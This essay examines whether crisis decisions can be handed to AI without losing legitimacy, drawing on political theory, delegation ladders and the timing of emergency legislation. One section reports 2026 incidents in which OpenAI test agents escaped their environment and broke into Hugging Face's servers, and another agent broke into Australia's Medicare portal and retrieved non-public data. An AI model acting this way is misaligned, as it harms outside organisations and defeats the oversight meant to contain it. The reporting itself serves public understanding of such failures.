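# Legitimacy limits on delegating crisis decisions to AI

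## What legitimacy and delegation mean in a crisis

Democratic governments usually make binding decisions slowly. Ministers propose, a legislature debates and votes, and courts hear complaints afterwards. An emergency may not leave time for that. Suppose malicious software is spreading from hospital to hospital, and the official on duty at the health ministry has about an hour before it reaches the next region. An AI system has analysed the incident reports and recommends ordering every hospital in that region off the network for two days. The order would probably stop the spread, but it would also halt scans, cancel operations and lengthen ambulance journeys, leaving some patients worse off. Parliament cannot meet before tomorrow afternoon. The official can sign the order, refuse, or use part of the hour to check the recommendation.

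Officials faced choices like this with human advisers long before AI. AI can now do much of the analysis and drafting in minutes, so the remaining human and legal steps take up a larger share of the response time (the time from the first sign of a crisis to a government measure taking effect). AI may also be the reason for the hurry. In a "takeoff", a period in which AI capabilities rise very quickly, partly because AI does the research that improves AI, the interval between a warning and a catastrophe could shrink. Nobody knows by how much, or whether it will happen at all. If it does, advisers, companies and frightened voters will urge governments to use AI to keep up. The opposing claim is that there is a "legitimacy floor", a minimum time that consent, accountability and contestation need, however fast the analysis runs.

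### The right to rule and the belief in it

In the normative sense, legitimacy is a government's right to make decisions that bind people. Philosophers disagree about what this right covers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), John Rawls thought legitimacy concerns when a state may coerce people, while Joseph Raz thought it concerns when a state's commands create a duty to obey. The hospital order raises both questions because the ministry issues a command and will presumably punish a hospital that ignores it.

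A legitimate decision can still be a bad one. Rawls held that institutions can be legitimate and unjust, because legitimacy is a less demanding standard than justice. By the same reasoning, the official might have the right to issue an order that turns out to be a mistake, and someone without that right might guess the correct order.

Perceived legitimacy is whether people believe that the government has the right to rule. The sociologist Max Weber, who made this sense famous, thought that people accept a political order out of respect for tradition, faith in a leader or trust in its legality, and that this acceptance makes an order more stable than self-interest or habit would. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies the idea to AI systems that already rank speech, filter applicants and triage claims. His main example is social media platforms, which gave far more people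 a way to speak and organise, but the public still came to question why a handful of firms should set the rules. Abiri concludes that a system can perform well without anyone accepting its authority. The example concerns private companies over many years, though, and people may judge an elected government differently when it has an hour to stop an attack.

Legitimacy can mean either the right to give an order or the public's belief in that right. The two can differ, since a frightened public may cheer an order that a ministry had no right to give, or resent one that it was entitled to give. Opinion polls can measure only the belief. The political theorist David Beetham tried to connect the two senses by arguing that power is legitimate when people's own beliefs about rightful rule would justify it, which is a stricter test than whether they approve of it. In what follows, "legitimacy" means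 the right itself and "perceived legitimacy" means the belief.

### Who decides, how, and with what result

One widely used scheme sorts the possible sources of a government's right to rule by stage of decision. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, starts from Abraham Lincoln's phrase about government by the people and for the people. On the input side, "by the people" means that binding decisions should come from the preferences of those they bind. On the output side, "for the people" means that decisions should serve the common interest and solve problems that people cannot solve alone or through markets. The output side also covers what a government must not do, and Scharpf places constitutional rights and independent courts there. He sees a tension between the two sides, because the wider the agreement a system insists on, the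 greater the risk that it adopts no effective solution.

Schmidt (2013), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, adds a stage between input and output, which she calls throughput. It covers what happens between citizens expressing their wishes and a policy taking effect: how competently officials work, whether they answer for what they do, how open the process is and whom they consult. For the hospital order, input legitimacy depends on who authorised the ministry to decide. Output legitimacy depends on whether disconnecting the hospitals protects patients without causing unacceptable harm. Throughput legitimacy depends on how the official used the hour, for instance whether anyone checked the recommendation, telephoned a hospital or wrote down the reasons.

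Schmidt thinks that good results can partly make up for thin participation, and the reverse. She does not think this holds for throughput, the quality of the decision process. A careful process will not persuade the public to forgive a bad result, but an incompetent, biased or corrupt one damages trust even when the result is good and participation was wide. Her argument is conceptual and concerns the European Union, and she does not measure these effects, so it is unclear how far it applies to emergencies. In her 2010 working paper on the same subject, she was more hopeful that participation, process and results could strengthen one another, and she conceded that the borders between them can be fuzzy.

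Theorists also disagree about how far good outcomes alone can make an authority legitimate. Thomas Hobbes thought that a sovereign, once established, stays legitimate as long as it protects its subjects. For Raz, an authority is legitimate if people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by relying on their own judgment, and this test does not require consent. Bernard Williams agreed that a state must first provide security, but he thought it must also justify *how* it does so. A reader who agrees with Hobbes will find the official's hour much less troubling than one who agrees with Williams.

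### Consent, accountability and contestation

Consent means that the people bound by a decision, or their elected representatives, have authorised the decision or the power to make it. When a town elects a council and the council sets the parking charges, the residents have consented to the charges in this sense, including those who voted for the losing candidates. The classic source is John Locke, who held that nobody can come under another's political power without agreeing to it, expressly or tacitly. Rawls, reading Locke, distinguished the consent that founds a political authority from the consent by which people go on accepting it. Many readers of Locke add that a government that violates basic natural rights loses its claim to obedience, whatever people once agreed to. Under this definition, consent in the hospital case could be a vote on the order itself or a statute passed years earlier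 that gave the ministry the power to issue it.

Accountability is a duty to explain a decision to a body that can question it and impose consequences. This definition follows Bovens (2007), whose *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* describes a relationship between an actor, such as a minister, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor has to tell the forum what happened and justify it. The forum can then ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences, from a fine to a forced resignation. For example, a head teacher who overspends is accountable if she has to explain it to school governors who can discipline her.

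Bovens deliberately defines accountability narrowly. Publishing documents does not count, because no particular body has to examine them. Consulting the public beforehand does not count either, because accountability concerns past conduct, although he accepts that the prospect of having to explain themselves also affects how people act. The forum needs the power to punish but does not have to use it.

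Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, used these conditions to rate six arrangements for governing AI. He rated the US Food and Drug Administration's regime for AI medical devices "strong". Manufacturers submit evidence before sale and report failures afterwards, advisory committees and Congress ask questions, and the agency can order a recall. He rated algorithmic risk scores in criminal sentencing "strained", partly because the companies that sell them can keep the method a trade secret. Rost acknowledges that these are one analyst's judgments, but they give concrete examples of the conditions holding and failing.

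Contestation is the ability of those affected by a decision to challenge it before someone who can change it. A driver who appeals against a parking fine to a tribunal that can cancel it is contesting the fine. The idea owes much to the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom a person is unfree when somebody else has an unchecked capacity to interfere in their life, even if that capacity is never used. On this view, people are protected by a practical power to challenge, review and override decisions. Accountability and contestation often take place in the same court, but an official must account to the forum whether or not anyone complains, while contestation starts with someone the decision affects, such as a hospital that thinks its machines are clean or a patient whose operation the order would cancel.

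### How much of the judging to hand over

Delegation means letting an AI system do part of the judging. It comes in degrees, and the hospital case can illustrate each of them.

| Rung | What the AI does | What the official still does |
|---|---|---|
| AI summarises | Condenses several hundred incident reports into a page | Works out the options and chooses |
| AI drafts options | Sets out three responses, with likely costs and a draft order for each | Compares them and chooses |
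| AI recommends one | Advises a two-day disconnection and gives reasons | Approves, amends or rejects the advice |
| AI acts unless vetoed | Will send the order in twenty minutes if nobody objects | Steps in or lets it go |
| AI acts alone | Sends the order | Learns of it afterwards |

Engineers have drawn ladders like this for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment from a distance. It adopts a newer scale from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025), which has five levels that describe the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver steps in when the agent fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission. The observer can only watch or use an emergency off switch. An AI that acts unless vetoed falls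 somewhere between these two levels, because the official can still stop a particular action but the AI does not wait for approval.

Engineering terms for AI autonomy need some care because the same word can describe nearly opposite arrangements. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of autonomy scales, includes one in which the AI is the "consultant", playing a substantive role when a human calls on it, and another in which the *user* is the consultant while the agent takes the initiative. These scales also classify software by how independently it completes a task for its user. A government order binds people who are not users, and the scales do not measure whether those people agreed to anything.

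The dispute about legitimacy mostly concerns the middle rung of the ladder, where AI recommends one course, and the rung above it, where AI acts unless vetoed. On both, a human remains formally in charge but may have very little time to form an independent view. Feng and colleagues list preventing disengagement and "meaningless approvals" as one of the open design problems for approvers. Rost argues more generally that oversight presupposes an overseer who can evaluate the system independently, which gets harder as the system's abilities outgrow the overseer's. The lower rungs are less contentious because ministers have always read summaries that others wrote, though a summary can leave out the fact that would have changed the decision. The same objections apply more strongly when AI acts alone, which is the hardest arrangement to defend for an order as drastic as the hospital one.

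Courts have already had to place an AI tool on this ladder, though outside a crisis. In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates whether a defendant will offend again. The court allowed judges to keep using the score as advice, but it required written warnings about the program's limits and barred judges from treating the score as the deciding factor. A sentencing judge, however, has far more than an hour to evaluate that advice.

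### What a state of emergency changes

A state of emergency lets a government take measures that the law would normally forbid, in order to protect the population. The usual grounds are war, natural disaster, epidemic and serious unrest. Declaring an emergency typically shifts power towards the executive and lets it restrict some rights for a time. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights allows states to suspend certain rights in a public emergency, but only as far as the situation requires, and they must notify the Secretary-General of the United Nations.

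South Africa's constitution shows how many checks on government can remain in place during an emergency. The president may declare an emergency only when war, insurrection, disaster or something comparable threatens the life of the nation and ordinary powers are not enough. The president can then issue regulations without waiting for a statute and may delegate that power to other authorities. The declaration lapses after 21 days unless the National Assembly extends it, for at most three months at a time. The Assembly can also strike down individual measures, and no measure may interfere with elections or the sittings of parliament. Courts can rule on whether the declaration and the measures under it are valid. Some rights, including life and human dignity, cannot be suspended, and the government cannot grant itself or its officials immunity for unlawful acts. The declaration therefore preserves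 the need for representatives' consent, the government's duty to answer for its actions and the right to challenge them, though some of these checks operate after the government has acted.

Emergency powers have not always been clearly defined or temporary. The German jurist Carl Schmitt, later a member of the Nazi Party, wrote of a "state of exception" in which the sovereign suspends the legal order itself by a decision that needs no basis in law. The Weimar Constitution allowed emergency powers that no law ever defined. After the Reichstag fire of 1933, President Hindenburg used them to suspend most civil liberties indefinitely, and within a month the Enabling Act let Hitler rule without the Reichstag's consent. Egypt remained under a state of emergency from 1981 to 2012, longer than any plausible crisis.

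A declaration of emergency widens what a government may order, but it does not settle how much of the judgment behind an order an official may leave to an AI system. It also may not save the official any time. The official needs no declaration if a statute already lets the ministry disconnect hospitals. Otherwise, the official must first find, brief and persuade whoever can declare an emergency, which takes up part of the same hour.

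## Where the time goes in a government's crisis response

The hospital official's hour began when the AI system delivered its recommendation. By then somebody had noticed the malicious software, hospitals had filed reports and the system had analysed them. After the official signed, technicians would still have to disconnect the machines and nurses would have to find the paper forms. Response time includes all of these steps, and AI can speed up only some of them.

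### Five stages

Most crisis measures pass through the stages below, though a government in a hurry may skip some or change their order.

| Stage | What happens | What AI can shorten | What waits on people, meetings or physical action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection and reporting | Someone notices trouble and tells an official who can act | Searching logs, test results or messages for a pattern | Deciding to report it, and reading the report |
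| Analysis and drafting | Officials work out the cause, compare options and write the order or bill | Most of the reading, modelling and writing | Laboratory tests, site visits, checking the AI's work |
| Authorisation | A minister, cabinet or legislature approves the measure | Briefing papers and redrafts | Gathering people, persuading them, voting |
| Notice and objection | Those affected learn of the measure and can respond | Translating, summarising and sorting replies | Hearing of it, taking advice, preparing a case |
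| Implementation | The measure takes effect | Sending instructions, updating software, planning routes | Moving staff and supplies, making things |

AI saves the most time in analysis and drafting, which are largely reading and writing. Its benefits in detection are mixed. Software can monitor network traffic all night, but an alert is useful only if the person who receives it acts on it and tells whoever has the power to respond.

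Attackers may also be getting faster. Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, claimed in November 2026 that AI had cut the time between the detection of a software flaw and its exploitation from about two and a half years to about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. The figure comes from a politician and has no stated method, so it deserves some caution. If it is even roughly right, attackers could exploit a newly detected flaw before the person responsible for the response wakes up.

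The time needed for implementation varies more than for any other stage. A bank can block a payment almost at once, but a field hospital needs tents, beds and nurses, and more computing can't get them there much sooner. Authorisation and objection are the hardest stages to speed up because they depend on people making up their minds.

### The arithmetic of a partial speed-up

Computer engineers ran into the same problem in the 1960s. Gene Amdahl, who designed mainframes at IBM, argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share, so the rest sets a limit on the gain. The formula that now carries his name, Amdahl's law, works for any process in which only one part gets faster. Let *p* be the share of the original time that this part takes, and let it become *s* times faster. Then:

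new time = old time × ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

However large *s* grows, the new time never falls below the old time multiplied by (1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical case, a government needs 30 days to respond to a crisis. Detection takes 4 days, analysis and drafting 12, authorisation 8 and implementation 6. The government skips advance notice, so that stage takes no time. Analysis and drafting make up 12 of the 30 days, so *p* is 0.4. If AI does this work 20 times faster, the 12 days shrink to 0.6 and the response takes 18.6 days. If AI does it instantly, the response takes 18 days.

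Making the analysis 20 times faster saves more than 11 days, and making it instant would save only about another 14 hours. Once a government has a good AI analyst, a better one will hardly shorten the response, although it might improve the advice.

The speed-up also changes which stage looks slow. Authorisation still takes about eight days, but that is now 43 per cent of an 18.6-day response, up from 27 per cent of the original 30 days. If AI also halved detection and took two days off implementation, the response would last 14.6 days, and authorisation would account for more than half of that time. A minister who wants to save another week will look at authorisation first.

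The formula simplifies what governments do. It has each stage end before the next begins, but ministers often negotiate while lawyers draft, and faster drafting then saves no time if the negotiations are still unfinished. The formula can also understate the gain from AI. When a legislature rejects a bill, the drafters have to start again, so some of the eight days of authorisation may be drafting time that AI could shorten. If analysis takes less effort, officials might ask for ten options instead of three, which would add work for the minister who has to read them all. With real figures the totals would differ, but some stages would still set a lower limit on the response time.

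### When the crisis speeds up too

The invented case speeds up the response but not the crisis. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse worry about the reverse, that AI will make events move faster than people can respond. They ask readers to imagine all the scientific, technical and political change of the century after 1925 happening in ten years.

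If the century after 1925 were compressed into ten years, an aircraft would cross the Pacific without stopping in late 1925 and people would walk on the moon in mid-1929. Some 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test, and the Second World War would last about seven months. The Cuban missile crisis would begin in late 1928 and last 31 hours instead of thirteen days. President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's ultimatum. Vasili Arkhipov, the Soviet officer who opposed firing a nuclear torpedo from a submarine, would have less than an hour to talk his captain out of it. Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks."

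MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that events would accelerate while people still thought, talked and learned at about their present speed and many institutions kept to their fixed schedules. If everything accelerated equally, including human thought, the same history would simply happen faster. To show the difference, they offer a second version in which the century runs at its actual pace but everyone is awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have less time to understand each development and more pressure to act on it.

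In the invented case, a crisis that moved ten times faster would give the government three days to respond instead of 30. Even if analysis were instant, the government would have to do the other 18 days of work six times faster.

The tenfold figure is an assumption about technological progress, and emergencies would not necessarily all speed up by the same factor. Cyberattacks might well unfold faster as AI improves, but river floods will not. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect progress to accelerate unevenly, with mathematics and computer science advancing faster than fields that need slow or expensive experiments. They also think that very capable AI advisers could help significantly, though human brains and institutional schedules would still hold decisions back.

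The missile crisis is also weaker evidence for a legitimacy floor than it first appears. Kennedy saw the photographs of the missile sites on 16 October 1962, and many of his advisers at first favoured an air strike. He announced a naval blockade on 22 October. The days of deliberation probably produced a better decision, but the group met in secret and the leaders of Congress heard the plan only shortly before the public did, so voters and their representatives had hardly any say. The episode therefore supports a minimum time for judging well, but it doesn't show whether consent, accountability and contestation need a minimum of their own.

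### How fast legislatures have moved

Legislatures have sometimes authorised emergency measures very quickly. The official records of Parliament and Congress date each step.

| Measure | Starting event | From event to bill | From bill to law |
|---|---|---|---|
| US authorisation of force, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 3 days | 4 days |
| US bank rescue, 2008 | Bankruptcy of Lehman Brothers, 15 September | 5 days | 13 days |
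| USA Patriot Act, 2001 | Attacks of 11 September | 42 days | 3 days |
| UK Coronavirus Act 2020 | First reports from Wuhan, 31 December 2019 | 79 days | 6 days |

In the table, the bank rescue is timed from the Treasury's draft of 20 September. The figures also depend on the starting event, and counting from the first confirmed British cases on 31 January 2020 would make the coronavirus figure a month shorter.

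The White House sent Congress a draft authorisation of force within a day of the 11 September attacks. Congressional leaders cut a phrase that would have let the president use force to pre-empt future terrorism in general, so even a few days' scrutiny narrowed the power. Both houses passed the authorisation on 14 September 2001, by 98 votes to 0 in the Senate and 420 to 1 in the House, and President Bush signed it four days later. It was still very broad, and presidents relied on it for two decades.

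The three-day figure for the Patriot Act, which widened the government's surveillance powers, understates the time spent on it. The bill that became law reached the House on 23 October, but the Justice Department had sent its own proposals to Congress in September, and both chambers had passed earlier versions by 12 October. During the negotiations Congress set several of the surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005. Members still had very little time to read the final text, because the House voted on it the day after it was introduced.

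In Britain, ministers introduced a coronavirus bill of more than 300 pages on Thursday 19 March 2020. The Commons took it through every stage the following Monday without a recorded vote, the Lords finished on Wednesday, and it became law that evening. It helped that officials had drafted legislation for an influenza pandemic some years before. Parliament took 6 of the 85 days between the first reports from Wuhan and the Act. The longest wait came earlier, while ministers were deciding what to do.

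The health secretary imposed England's first lockdown through regulations under a 1984 public health statute, not through the Coronavirus Act. The regulations took effect on 26 March, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May. The question of how far an old statute can supply consent for a new measure belongs in the discussion of advance authorisation.

Of the four measures, the bank rescue spent longest in the legislature. The House rejected the first version on 29 September by 228 votes to 205, and the Dow Jones share index fell by about 7 per cent that day. The Senate passed a revised version on 1 October, the House followed on 3 October and Bush signed it within hours. The Treasury bought its first bank shares on 28 October, 25 days later, which was longer than Congress had taken to pass the bill.

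American agencies can also skip one of the slow stages. The Administrative Procedure Act normally requires an agency to publish a proposed rule and consider public comments before it issues the final one. An agency may skip these steps for "good cause", when it finds them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2012 that agencies had published about 35 per cent of major rules between 2003 and 2010 without a prior proposal, although good cause was not the reason in every case.

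Drafting a rule can take weeks even when an agency doesn't wait for public comment. On 9 September 2021, President Biden announced that staff in hospitals and other health facilities receiving federal money would have to be vaccinated against COVID-19. The agency responsible published the rule 57 days later, on 5 November, and invited comments only afterwards. Opponents argued that the agency could hardly claim urgency after taking two months to issue the rule. The Supreme Court disagreed in *Biden v. Missouri* (2022), holding that two months was not an unreasonable time to prepare a 73-page rule.

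If AI cut the drafting in a case like that to a week, the agency could take comments for 30 days and still publish about three weeks sooner than it did. It could also publish after a week without taking comments, and claim that waiting for them would make the delay five times as long. An agency under pressure will probably be tempted to skip the comments.

### Delay worth keeping and delay worth losing

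Some of these waits gave people a say, and others were only inconvenient. *The challenge of instant democracy* (Zielonka, 2023) argues that democracy by nature slows decisions to make room for public deliberation, citizen participation, parliamentary oversight and judicial control. Zielonka complains that Europe has for years governed in a rush and largely by decree, and mentions that Swiss authorities merged the country's two largest banks practically over a weekend. But he also complains that challenges needing an immediate response get stuck in partisan quarrels in parliaments and courts.

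As a rough test, a delay serves legitimacy if it lets somebody outside the deciding office authorise, question or challenge the measure. It is friction if it could be removed without taking away anyone's say or making the decision worse. Delays caused by unread emails, incompatible databases or waiting for a signature from an official who never refuses are friction. Time spent checking whether a recommendation is correct falls between the two, because it improves the decision but gives nobody outside the office a say.

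Two weeks of apparent obstruction added safeguards to the bank rescue. The Treasury's first draft was three pages long and asked for authority to spend up to 700 billion dollars. It also barred courts and other agencies from reviewing the treasury secretary's decisions. The Act that passed released the money in stages and set up a special inspector general and a congressional oversight panel. It allowed courts to overturn arbitrary or unlawful decisions, though it restricted their power to halt purchases while a case was running. The delay improved accountability and contestation, but it also contributed to falling markets. People disagree about whether the House's first vote was a partisan quarrel or a refusal of consent, and Zielonka's distinction does not settle the question.

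A single delay can also be partly useful and partly avoidable. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results. They suggest that one cause may have been a requirement to give at least 15 days' public notice of advisory meetings. Notice gives outside scientists and patients time to prepare and attend. But the agency knew that results were coming, so it could perhaps have announced a provisional date in advance, which would have kept the notice period and avoided most of the wait.

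Enow, in *The 30-Day problem*, makes a similar case about government purchasing. In January 2026 the Pentagon told its departments to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, while traditional procurement can take years. Enow wants democracies to make oversight more efficient without giving it up, and warns that speed without scrutiny also does harm. According to the essay, false positives from China's COVID-tracking apps trapped millions of people in lockdowns, and the errors compounded because people had no effective way to challenge them. Enow offers examples but no measurements, so the essay cannot show how often slower procedures catch such mistakes. The examples do suggest that a system can be quick to deploy but slow to correct, and the number of days to deployment doesn't measure how long correction takes.

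### Two AI incidents of 2026

Two incidents involving OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, show where time can be lost before a government has a decision to make. In both, AI agents (programs that pursue a task by taking actions on a computer) broke into other organisations' systems. Neither case led to an emergency order, but both are useful because investigators and parliamentarians have since established many of the dates.

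The first victim was Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI's agents attacked it between 11 and 13 July, during internal cybersecurity tests. Tom's Hardware, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that Hugging Face ended the intrusion two days after detecting it, with help from an open-weight Chinese model. On 16 July Hugging Face published an account of the attack and said it had told the police, but it did not know who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

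OpenAI also took days to connect its own incident with the one at Hugging Face. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, records that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 19 July OpenAI found that its agents had attacked one of its own internal systems, and began cancelling the login credentials they had reached. The next day it asked Hugging Face to help cancel some of Hugging Face's credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and OpenAI then realised that the two incidents were the same. It told the public on 21 July, ten days after the attack began.

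Later findings put the first sign several weeks earlier. OpenAI disclosed in its technical report of 26 August that an internal team had seen models reach the open internet from their test environment in late May, and that an alert in June had not stopped the evaluation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) adds that the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. The attack came roughly six weeks after the first sign in late May, and OpenAI traced it to its own models about eight weeks after that sign. Faster analysis in July would have saved a few days, while acting on the May or June warning might have prevented the attack.

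The independent inquiry has limits too. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis the same day, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, so it covers the attack closely and the earlier warnings much less. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), published on 5 November, still relied on the August reports. It mentions that the investigators had used AI agents to help read an enormous volume of records, and that the records missed some of the activity. The agents shortened the reading but could not recover activity that was never logged.

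The second incident had started earlier and took much longer to become public. An OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June (early on 19 June in Canberra). It retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of messages, which the government tabled in parliament on 23 November, to reconstruct what followed.

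| Date in Canberra, 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | Agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff first see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm the vulnerability | 88 |
| About 19 September | Prime minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |

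OpenAI accounts for the first 83 of the 92 days. For up to 54 of them it had not noticed the breach, which it found when it reviewed billions of agent runs. Better automatic monitoring could shorten that period. For at least the next 29 days, OpenAI knew about the breach and did not tell the Australian government. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, met the deputy prime minister on 1 September without mentioning it, according to Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*, which draws on reporting by Guardian Australia.

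According to the same report, OpenAI's legal and security teams used AI to write parts of the five-paragraph email. People then checked it and sent it to a mailbox that the agency read once a day. The AI may have saved the teams half an hour, but the email went out four weeks late.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, explained the choice of mailbox to a parliamentary hearing on 6 October. Staff had treated the breach as a technical problem and wanted to deal with their technical counterparts, according to TVN24's *OpenAI przeprasza*, which cites the BBC. Kwon accepted that this was a mistake. Australians had no chance to authorise, question or challenge anything during the 29 days, so by the test above those days were friction. They were harmful because the people who could have asked questions did not know there was anything to ask about.

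On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. The small news site Bot Mutiny reports in *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) that one was to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and that the government did not release the review's findings. *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026), a Reuters account carried by The Express Tribune, describes the plans, which include a new regulator. The government has not yet said how long companies will have to report. A short deadline would bring warnings in sooner, but the first reports would contain more guesses and false alarms for officials to sort through.

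Kwon told the hearing that OpenAI now monitors its tests in real time and notifies those affected before it fully understands what happened, and that it had told the government of New South Wales about a later breach within 48 hours. That is one case, reported by the company itself. If companies do report that quickly, most of the remaining delay will be on the government's side. In the Medicare case, the warning took nine days to get from a public mailbox to the prime minister's office. Staff spent some of that time checking that the flaw was real, which was worth doing, but the email also sat unread for almost 36 hours and was delayed further by a weekend.

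## Why consent, accountability and contestation take time

In the hypothetical 30-day response, authorisation took eight days because people had to meet, argue and vote. A government could save most of that time by letting one minister decide alone, or nearly all of it by letting an AI system decide. Amdahl's law doesn't rule out either option, but people who believe in a legitimacy floor think the government would lose part of its right to make the decision. Their argument has four steps.

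1. A decision that binds people is legitimate only if they or their representatives have authorised it, someone answers for it, and those it affects can challenge it.
2. To authorise, question or challenge a decision, people have to learn of it, form a view and respond.
3. People do these things at a human pace, and an AI system cannot do them on people's behalf without the act ceasing to be theirs.
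4. So there is a minimum time that faster analysis cannot remove.

A reader who agrees with Hobbes that protection is enough for legitimacy will stop at step 1. Readers who go further can still disagree about how strict the other conditions are. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) defends a strict version, which requires accountability, consent, an unbroken chain of authorisation from the decision back to the people, and a way to correct mistakes. It argues that each of these presupposes the others and that all of them fail together when the chain breaks. On this version, an order that falls below the threshold has no authority. On a looser version, a decision that lacks one condition is less legitimate without being illegitimate, and a government in a hurry might reasonably accept some loss of legitimacy.

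### How speed favours the executive

The worry about hurried government is much older than AI. Scheuerman's 2002 article *Constitutionalism in an Age of Speed* traces it to how liberal thinkers since Montesquieu have justified legislatures. They argued that a law deserves obedience partly because many members with different views have debated it at length. Alexander Hamilton, defending the draft US Constitution in the *Federalist* essays, wrote that in a legislature "promptitude of decision is oftener an evil than a benefit". But he wanted a single president because one person can act quickly and in secret.

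Scheuerman argues that if people keep believing the executive is the quickest branch while social and economic life speeds up and events keep demanding quick action, more and more decisions will seem to belong with the executive. A legislature can try to keep up, but if it hurries, it gives up the deliberation that earned it its standing, as Congress nearly did with the Patriot Act. Presidents and ministers also have a motive to exaggerate or even manufacture crises, since their speed counts for most in an emergency.

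This is a theory about institutions, and Scheuerman concedes that only systematic research could show whether acceleration has enlarged executive power. AI could well strengthen the effect, because a ministry can use it to write an order in minutes, while a legislature with the same software still has to assemble and vote.

Sometimes a politician is in a hurry when the situation is not urgent. Donald Trump declared a national emergency in February 2019 to pay for a border wall, just after Congress had refused him the money in its budget. "I just want to get it done faster, that's all," he said. Scheuerman's *President Trump's 'Get it Done Faster' Emergency* (Verfassungsblog, 2019) separates two claims that usually justify emergency rule. The first is that the threat is moving fast, as in Locke's example of pulling down an innocent man's house to stop a fire spreading from next door, and the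 second is that only the executive can respond in time. Neither claim was true of the wall. The malicious software in the hospitals is clearly a fast-moving threat, and only the executive can respond in time if Parliament cannot meet until tomorrow afternoon.

### Why a collective will forms slowly

The German sociologist Hartmut Rosa argues in *Resonant Sovereignty* that the idea of a sovereign people is plausible only while politics can set the pace of social life or keep up with it. He doubts that it can do so for long, because modern societies have to keep growing, innovating and speeding up merely to preserve their existing institutions. In Torres and Rosa's interview *Acceleration theory, temporal regimes, and politics today* (2021), he adds that no comparable force pushes the other way, and that most slowdowns are side effects, like traffic jams, or reactions, like the slow food movement.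 If he is right, democracies cannot expect a calmer period in which to deliberate.

Rosa argues that politics cannot simply speed up along with everything else, because democracies have to deliberate widely and reconcile many interests. If a town is deciding whether to flood some farmland to save its centre, the farmers do not know what they would accept until they hear what compensation the town offers. The shopkeepers do not know what they would pay until they hear what the farmers want, and some of them will change their minds when they learn whose house is on the low ground. Each round of talk depends on the one before, so the rounds cannot run in parallel, even with more computing power.

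Rosa does not value slowness for its own sake, and says in the interview that a fast ambulance is better than a slow one. He also notes that political action, not the virus itself, stopped the football leagues and grounded aircraft in 2020. Governments evidently could set the pace of social life when they chose to, which is in tension with his more pessimistic claims about sovereignty. But executives took most of this action, as in England's first lockdown, so the episode supports Scheuerman's account more than it refutes Rosa's.

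### Where the time falls

Step 2 treats consent, accountability and contestation alike, although they need different amounts of time and need it at different moments.

Direct consent is very slow. A referendum on the hospital order would take weeks, most of them spent explaining the question to voters. Representatives are quicker because there are fewer of them and bargaining is part of their job, but they still have to read what they vote on. At two minutes a page, a member of parliament needed about ten hours to read the 300-page coronavirus bill. An AI summary would have cut the reading to a few minutes, but the member would have had to rely on whoever or whatever chose what to leave out.

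Engin and colleagues think consent requires more than a vote. In their view, people consent only if they can in practice understand and shape the arrangements that govern them, and otherwise there is only the appearance of consent. Schools, newspapers and political parties take years to build this capacity, and no government can improvise it during an emergency. But much of the time that consent needs can be spent before a crisis begins.

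Under German constitutional law, as Engel (2026) explains in *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, officials need an explicit statutory power to interfere with someone's freedom or property. Their appointments must also trace back through the government to parliament and the voters. Both the statute and the appointments can be in place before the first hospital reports a fault, so consent adds nothing to the response time. The dispute is then about whether a vote on a general power, perhaps years earlier, covers the specific order.

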